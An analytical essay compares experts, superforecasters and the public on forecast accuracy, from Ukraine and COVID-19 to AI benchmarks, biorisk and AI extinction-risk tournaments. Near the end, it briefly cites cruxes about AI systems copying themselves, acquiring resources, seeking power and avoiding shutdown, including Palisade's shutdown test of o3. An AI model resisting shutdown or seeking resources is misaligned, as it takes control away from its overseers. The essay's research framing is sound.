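Forecasts that assume slow change do well in most years but fail in the memorable ones. Gardner and Tetlock noted that *The Economist*'s forecast for 2011 didn't mention the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami or the killing of Osama bin Laden, the three biggest events of that year's first half. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a closer test because both specialists and outsiders forecast it. US intelligence called the risk notable in early December 2021 and very high later. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put it above 50% until mid-February, IFP reports, and on February 18 they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. The battle for the city began a week later. The specialists had information that the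 outsiders lacked, and assuming slow change made the outsiders slower to raise their estimates. This is a single case, though, and the same assumption would have been right about many threatened invasions that never came.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Identifying the top forecasters requires many questions that resolve quickly. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise a tournament organizer to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. They acknowledge that this won't work for questions that take many years to resolve. AI Impacts describes geopolitical events as somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty. Few older forecasts can supply the missing long-range results because, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes, many were too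 vague to score.

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and highly educated generalists to forecast events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 all the outcomes were known, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. One set of questions was about which of roughly 20 countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers. India and Pakistan did in 1998, and North Korea followed with its first test in 2006. The other set, asked only in 1997, covered 40 possible secessions and border changes, 9 of which happened.

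| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: share of forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: share of forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |

The specialists beat the generalists on questions about nuclear weapons. They also beat a base rate that the researchers calculated with hindsight, which no forecaster could have known at the time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up, found that the specialists kept their lead at every time span and at every threshold for raising an alarm. Specialist knowledge brought no advantage on questions about borders.

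Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. The nuclear specialists' average score, where higher is worse, rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. Some of that increase was unavoidable because more countries had time to change. On borders, errors grew about two and a half times as fast, and when the researchers extended the trend, they found that both groups would do no better than a coin toss soon after 50 years. The XPT asked about 2100, which was 78 years away.

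Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists did better because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has comparable principles for predicting when a country will break up. They also think a few questions would reproduce most of the specialists' judgments: whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies could reassure it or pressure could stop it. The specialists knew to ask these questions, and in 1997 one of them picked out South Asia and North Korea and thought sanctions would not overcome national feeling there. For AI, the result could support either side, because the risk depends partly on engineering and partly on the kind of politics that the border specialists failed to predict.

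The study is small and rough. Only 4 of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale moved in steps of 10%, so people had to round small risks to 0% or 10%, and 65% of the forecasts were zero. Tetlock had also picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right. Most importantly for the XPT, the generalists weren't superforecasters, because nobody had identified any yet. Superforecasters' accuracy beyond a few years remains untested, and the best available evidence on 25-year forecasts of a dangerous technology favors specialists.

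### COVID-19 as a test

The early months of COVID-19 came closer to the situation with AI. Pandemics have a long history, but the virus was new, and in spring 2020 nobody knew how deadly it was or how governments and the public would respond. That April, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. Participants made four predictions about the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

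| Prediction for the UK by the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |

The experts were closer on every question, including a fourth about the worldwide death rate. Their knowledge helped most with infections and the death rate, where laypeople were off by large factors, and much less with the number of deaths. Expertise therefore improved estimates in a partly new situation, but the experts were still far too confident. If their ranges had been well calibrated, about three of the four would have contained the outcome. On average 1.8 did, compared with 0.7 for the numerate laypeople and 0.5 for the public as a whole.

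Recchia and colleagues found these experts through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians. Specialists in modeling infectious disease had done no better a month earlier. In mid-March, 18 of them estimated how many cases the United States would have reported by March 29, and their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500. The actual count was 139,061, which exceeded the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had thought plausible.

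The survey didn't include trained forecasters, but a separate comparison did. In early May 2020, the modelers' median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths that year was 256,000, and that of Metaculus users was 197,000. The final count was 379,705. The modelers' median was closer, but their 80% range stretched from 118,000 to 1.2 million. The Metaculus range of 120,000 to 460,000 also contained the outcome and was much more informative. On other questions about American cases and deaths, Metaculus users beat a panel of experts. An anonymous Metaculus user also gave one of the earliest warnings about the virus, when many public health experts were playing down the danger.

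Neither group comes out clearly ahead, and no simple rule would correct their errors. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, even several of the published "best case" forecasts predicted more deaths than occurred, but in 2020 experts expected too few deaths from COVID-19. Someone who discounted experts' warnings because of Ebola would have underestimated COVID-19 deaths by even more than the experts did.

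### Rare and extreme outcomes

Tournaments consist mostly of yes-or-no questions, and in 2013 Tetlock and Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for his books on rare events, jointly argued that skill at these need not extend to questions of how bad things will get. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give a 2% chance that a river will top its flood wall this year. One expects any flood to be shallow and cost $10 million. The other thinks one flood in ten would submerge the city and cost $5 billion. A tournament scored only on whether the river tops the wall would give them identical scores. But the first expects average losses of $200,000 a year and the second about $10 million, so a city that trusted the wrong forecaster would spend too much or too little on its wall.

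Extinction is a yes-or-no question, so the argument applies only to the reasoning behind the answer, which depends on how likely a bad outcome is to become the worst one. The XPT groups differed less on that likelihood than in their extinction forecasts. The experts' median for extinction was 25% of their median for an AI catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was 18% of theirs. These ratios are approximate because the medians come from separate questions, but most of the gap in the extinction forecasts seems to come from disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

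A second problem is that the Brier score hardly rewards accuracy about small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters give 3% and 0.38% to a rare disaster. If it doesn't happen, their scores differ by less than 0.001. If it does, they score 0.94 and 0.99, a difference that would almost vanish in an average over 200 questions. Superforecasters therefore earned their title under a scoring rule that gave them little incentive to work out which of these numbers was right. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophic risks, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the disaster occurred, the two forecasters would score 3.5 and 5.6, a much larger penalty for the one who had nearly ruled it out.

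A single event can determine which group of forecasters scores better. In 1997 Tetlock also asked his participants whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The proliferation specialists put the chance at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, even though their reasoning would have been the same. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that top forecasters may be especially vulnerable to this kind of shock, because the habits that win tournaments are suited to ordinary periods. They add that nobody can know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year, and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

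## Who was closer when AI did something new?

Since 2022, AI has repeatedly done things no machine had done before, and experts and superforecasters had estimated the probability of several of them in advance. These events are far smaller in scale than extinction, but they allow a direct comparison of the two groups on questions where past frequencies were a poor guide.

### Four AI results in the tournament

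By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Three of the questions were about AI's scores on standard tests: MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to each outcome that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

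| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, though the experts did so by less every time. The actual test scores were all higher than the forecasters anticipated, and the gold medal came sooner. The consistent direction of these errors matters more than the low probability given to any one score, because many scores are possible.

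How much this favors the experts depends on how many separate surprises the four results represent. If the results were independent, the experts gave all four together about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and someone who started with no preference between the groups should strongly favor the experts on AI progress. But all four came from the same general improvement in language models. If they count as one surprise, the factor is only about three. That factor is still a good reason to listen to the experts first about the next AI milestone, though they gave the gold medal less than a 10% chance.

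### Level overall, and no better than simple rules

Across all 38 questions, the experts lose their lead, and superforecasters were almost as accurate as experts answering in their own field. Among superforecasters and experts, the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. That gap could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile, so both superforecasters and experts clearly had some skill.

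Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two mechanical rules. One predicts no change, so if no country has used a nuclear weapon lately, it predicts that none will. The other extends the current trend, so if a price has fallen by $1 a year, it predicts another $1 fall next year. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

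The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed completely on the Olympiad question, since no AI system had ever won gold. An average over mostly uneventful questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a method or a group of people performs when something unprecedented happens.

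Participants in the same tournament expected too much of climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why forecasters underestimated AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tons from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

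The climate results also suggest that experts may have been closer on AI only because they tend to expect more change in their own field. In both fields, experts expected more change than superforecasters did, which put them closer on AI, where progress was fast, and further off on climate technology, where it was slow. People who choose to work on a technology probably tend to believe in it. There are too few questions here to distinguish this optimism from real understanding.

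### How much of the lead was early news?

Experts may also have done better because they heard about new results sooner. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had been commissioning forecasts of the same tests since 2021. In the first year, forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected a top MATH score of 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%. The jump came from Minerva, a model that raised the record from 7% to 50% within a few weeks of the XPT's opening.

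*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in their first round of forecasts, the XPT's superforecasters were 95% sure that the MATH record would still be below 55% in 2024. Minerva had already scored almost that high. The experts didn't make this mistake, though Steinhardt notes that they may simply have learned of Minerva in time. By October, the superforecasters had raised their estimates, but these were still lower than the experts'.

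Some specialists knew much more than the public. A reader who had taken part in the XPT commented under Steinhardt's essay that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before its release. Others may have had hints that they felt free to use. Such early news helps forecasters predict next year's test scores, but it helps very little with a forecast about 2100.

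Steinhardt's ranking of the forecasters doesn't separate cleanly into specialists and generalists. He ranked his own forecasts and those of Metaculus users roughly equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind's superforecasters. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its users can't have needed professional knowledge to do well, although those who answer its AI questions probably follow the field closely. His ranking of the XPT groups was provisional because their questions were about 2024, but the Institute later scored their forecasts and found the same order.

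A year earlier, he had thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. In the XPT, experts wrote down numbers and had a small financial incentive to be accurate, and he concluded that they could forecast well under those conditions. So an AI researcher's offhand remark about the chance of extinction deserves less weight than a considered forecast from the same person.

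### Forecasts made since 2025

Later forecasters had seen ChatGPT and several years of rapid progress, but most were still too cautious. The table draws on Todd's October 2026 comparison. Its programming figures also draw on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a LEAP survey from late 2025. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes 80% of the time, as measured by the research group METR.

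| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) score | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
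| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming result is somewhat ambiguous. The 33% came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 5 of 15 problems. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each but three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that those models hadn't. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, presumably for a different set of problems. On either score, AI reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early.

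According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a good forecaster could have taken whatever those leaders promised within six months and expected it in six to 18 months. The groups closer to the technology were therefore more accurate, as we would expect if specialist knowledge helps. But company leaders also benefit from making bold promises, and bold forecasts do well during a boom whether or not they are based on knowledge.

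Some specialists expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, included measurable predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's authors (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of published predictions, likewise found that most had overestimated what AI would be able to do in 2025. People who expect dramatic change are more likely to publish predictions, so these forecasters aren't representative of specialists. Surveys and panels, which also include people who expect less dramatic change, mostly underestimated progress.

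The most accurate forecasts came from a survey of 421 people with a strong interest in AI, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less. At the start of 2025, their median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their forecasts were almost exactly right on a machine-learning research test and somewhat too high on a software engineering test. They were too low on computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual).

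Three-quarters of these people also gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. So people who are very worried about AI can be good judges of its near-term progress. But within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

### Which trend should a forecaster extend?

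The success of simple rules in the XPT suggests that forecasters should just extend the trend in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) made a similar case for asking AI experts about the future. It argued that although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and that experts could use the same kind of regularity in AI. In Epoch AI's survey, some people whose cybersecurity forecasts were too low had reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending past scores.

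Extrapolation still requires choosing a trend, as Todd found when he expected AI's faster pace since 2024 to fade. Revenue was even harder to extrapolate. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to be earning at a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. Many had doubled or tripled the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, in line with past growth. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but revenue then grew by a factor of 4.8, so even tripling the true figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

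Choosing how much of the past to extrapolate from is much like choosing a reference class, except that a forecaster who chooses badly finds out within a year or two. LEAP's panelists have since had a chance to revise their longer-range outlook, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

### One solved problem in 25 years

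The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a prize for the first correct solution. By 2025, 25 years after the prizes were announced, mathematicians had solved one of them. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 on a somewhat easier question, whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. Their median forecasts were a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. Todd estimated 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other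 important open problems.

Many of the people with low forecasts had argued from the base rate. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, and at a constant rate the chance of at least one more within t years is

1 − e^(−0.04t)

Counting from the time of the survey, this gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians for the first two dates were almost the same as these figures, as would be expected if they thought AI would make no difference to mathematics before the 2030s. But some experts thought the early dates were nearly impossible whatever AI could do, because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and award.

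Most people with high forecasts didn't discuss base rates, or argued that AI had made them irrelevant. They pointed to the Olympiad gold medals and rising FrontierMath scores. In January 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within 18 months. People with high forecasts took this seriously, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate publicity. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's announcement came about two months after the 18 months ended.

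In this case, reasoning from what the new AI systems could do gave a better forecast than the base rate, which came from people working without capable AI. But this didn't favor experts as a group, since their median forecast was no better than the public's. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. One specialist wrote that the current generation of AI didn't seem able to do this kind of creative mathematics at all. Expertise helped only those who gave more weight to the new evidence than to the base rate, and someone choosing among experts in 2025 would have had to guess which ones they were.

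### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In biology, forecasters also had to judge how a new AI ability would affect the risk of mass deaths. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Among other questions, they asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

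The mistake mattered because the participants thought this ability would make a human-caused epidemic more likely. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match the virologists. The generalists' answers were similar. Anyone who stood by both estimates should have multiplied their forecast by five on learning about o3. Experts also thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if, in that scenario, AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' protections and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

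However, a test score may be a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory. In summer 2025 a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks used in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the others to use AI models as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with forecasts by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

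| Novices who would complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters expected too much of AI, and the superforecasters were closest. Virologists know the work best but may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners, which would explain why they were so far off even about the group without AI. The samples were small, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. After seeing the results, participants lowered their median estimate of a major outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

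The trial fits a common argument for superforecasters' caution, which is that AI's abilities grow faster than its real-world effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one LEAP panelist compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because regulations and physical obstacles hold back AI's use. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. The main exception is revenue, which grew faster than even enthusiasts predicted.

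### When the subject was forecasting itself

On at least one question, superforecasters expected AI to progress faster than experts did. A LEAP survey asked participants when AI would beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with a 2024 group of superforecasters. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled forecasters on this test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November AI equaled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

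On this question, the superforecasters were the ones with professional knowledge of the subject, and they were closer than the AI experts. This is only one forecast, and drawing level is not quite the same as winning, but the result fits the idea that knowing a subject helps people notice when AI is about to change it. Even this knowledge had limits, since de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, admits that only a year earlier he had doubted whether language models were the right tool for the job.

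### From AI's abilities to extinction

Accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions had no clear relation to beliefs about extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody can build a track record of forecasting artificial general intelligence itself, and recommends scoring people on AI milestones six to 24 months away instead. Such milestones mostly test whether someone can foresee what AI will be able to do. A forecast of extinction also depends on whether AI will use those abilities against people and whether anyone could stop it.

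The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, the result will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one; otherwise, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.

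## Did argument or new evidence bring the groups together?

Experts and superforecasters could move closer before any forecast resolves, either by persuading each other or by responding to the same news. In the XPT they hardly moved, but they had only four months to cover dozens of questions, and some had probably never heard the arguments about AI before. The Forecasting Research Institute later gave a small group eight weeks in 2023 to argue about AI alone, and since 2025 it has repeatedly surveyed a much larger panel as the technology changed.

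### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute chose the 22 people in its 2023 adversarial collaboration because they disagreed. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts. The 11 worried participants were all domain experts. The Institute found them through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31, according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

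Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 in which AI causes either human extinction or a collapse from which civilization doesn't recover. A collapse counted only if world output fell below $1 trillion a year, about a hundredth of its 2022 level, or the population fell below 1 million, and stayed there for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

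Much of that small change came from news events rather than the arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. They learned something about how society responds to AI, but they could have learned it without talking to a skeptic.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. Each side could summarize the other's arguments, including the worried side's point about base rates, during the project and in later surveys. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the other side left out the worried participants' first argument, that humanity survives only if many things go right, some of them unlikely.

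That omission could matter a lot. Suppose an outcome requires five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, so the chance of all five is 33%. The risk of disaster is then 33% if disaster requires the five steps, but 67% if survival does. The choice between these two framings depends on what one expects by default, which was slow change for the skeptics and displacement by a more intelligent species for the worried participants.

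Another reader thought the worried side relied on long theoretical arguments because of its position in the debate. Nobody has yet built a technology that could kill everyone, so a skeptic can point to the record, while anyone who predicts a break with the record has to explain why it will happen. A third reader answered that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and took their failure to persuade capable people with good forecasting records as strong evidence against them. This reader found that evidence especially strong because superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, while safety researchers may have staked their careers and sense of purpose on the danger. The point about incentives is fair, but the rest of the reply assumes that superforecasters are good judges of theoretical arguments about unprecedented events, which nobody has shown.

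### The evidence that would change their minds

The Institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Most would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the skeptic and the worried participant in a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

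The laws of probability limit how much resolving any crux can be expected to narrow the gap between the groups. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is already the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If both groups agree on how likely each answer is, they should expect the gap afterwards to be at least as large as it is now, so they can expect to move closer only if they disagree about those likelihoods.

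Suppose, for example, that a worried participant thinks METR has a 60% chance of finding these abilities, and a skeptic thinks it has a 20% chance.

| | Risk now | If METR finds the abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 20% | 26% | 11% |
| Skeptic | 0.12% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Difference in percentage points | 19.9 | 25.5 | 11.0 |
| Worried estimate divided by skeptic's | 167 | 52 | 440 |

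If the chance of a positive finding is 40%, halfway between the two, the average gap afterwards is 16.8 points. But the table also shows that whether the two move closer depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. After a positive finding, the skeptic's estimate more than quadruples and the ratio between the two estimates falls sharply, but the gap in percentage points grows. After a negative finding, the ratio rises and the gap in points shrinks. The Institute's 5% refers to percentage points, so a change of mind by someone who starts near zero counts for little.

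The directions in the example match what participants said. The skeptics doubted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The worried participants said they would relax somewhat if years passed without such demonstrations. Palisade's shutdown test of o3 covers only part of the question, which also requires the system to copy itself and acquire resources.

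The answer to a single question could still change an individual's forecast a lot. For at least half of each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In their example of a question this informative, someone who puts the risk at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of an answer that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Any other answer would raise it to 29.7%.

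The trouble was that the two groups expected different evidence to change their minds. The most informative questions for the worried participants were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while those for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Neither group would have changed its view much in response to AI's near-term effect on the economy or its progress in many abilities. Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably sensible, because peers who change their minds have usually seen something surprising, but they couldn't rule out conformity.

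The groups' estimates were closer when the Institute asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. It asked for the chance that AI would, within a thousand years, cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, with average well-being below 4 out of 10. The worried participants' median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The worried participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly. If the skeptics had spread theirs perfectly evenly, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 20 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe.

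Part of the original gap came from disagreement about how hard it is to kill everyone. The skeptics' median probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The worried participants' median was 32%. The skeptics did not regard their own numbers as reassuring. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

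### Two explanations for the stalemate

Karger and colleagues tried to explain the same lack of movement in the XPT. They suggested that participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier to get away with when nobody will be able to check the forecast for decades. That would make it less puzzling that four months of discussion had so little effect than if participants had been methodically weighing evidence about the distant future. Two findings fit this explanation. The people most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

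A rival explanation is that both sides reasoned well but started from different prior probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, people who agree on how much more likely a piece of evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't should multiply their odds by the same factor. If that factor is three, a skeptic should go from 0.12% to about 0.36% and a worried participant from 20% to 43%, so the gap between them grows in percentage points even though they agree about the evidence. Bringing the skeptic to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

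The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners with the same prior can't keep disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. If their priors differ, the theorem doesn't apply, and two honest people can disagree indefinitely.

The findings about extreme forecasts don't clearly favor either explanation. Someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it outperforms people could reasonably give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The overestimates of other people's forecasts are slightly more informative. People who know little about others can reasonably use their own opinion as a clue to what those others think, but XPT participants spent months reading one another's reasons, so by the end they should have needed that clue much less.

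The appeal to different priors also has a weakness, because skeptics would need to be very confident in their prior to reach their median of 0.12%. If a skeptic gave even a 1% chance that 20% was the right estimate, that possibility alone would contribute 0.2%, which is more than the median. Such confidence might be justified for an event with a long record, but for AI it would have to rest on a choice between rival reference classes that no outcome has tested.

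Temperament may explain some of the difference in the groups' starting estimates. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more email, so the Institute suspects they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried participants were more open to new experience. If personality strongly influences people's starting estimates, the gap between the groups is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

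The explanations imply different responses to new evidence. Someone reasoning consistently from an unusual prior should revise by the amount they said they would, while someone looking for confirmation will tend to find a reason to dismiss the evidence. Participants in the 2023 project gave numerical estimates of how they would respond to each crux, and most of those questions resolve in 2030.

### How forecasts changed after 2025

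LEAP provides an earlier test of how people respond to events. Its panelists fill in surveys instead of debating, and Murphy and colleagues report that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three. Changes in their answers are therefore more likely to come from news about AI than from prolonged argument. LEAP's superforecasters are similar to the XPT's. Most of them qualified through the original geopolitical tournament, and the rest through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

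In its first survey, in summer 2025, LEAP asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and compared the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

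| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The difference between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. By then the two groups' probabilities were nearly identical, at 35% and 34% for level 8 and 24% and 23% for level 9.

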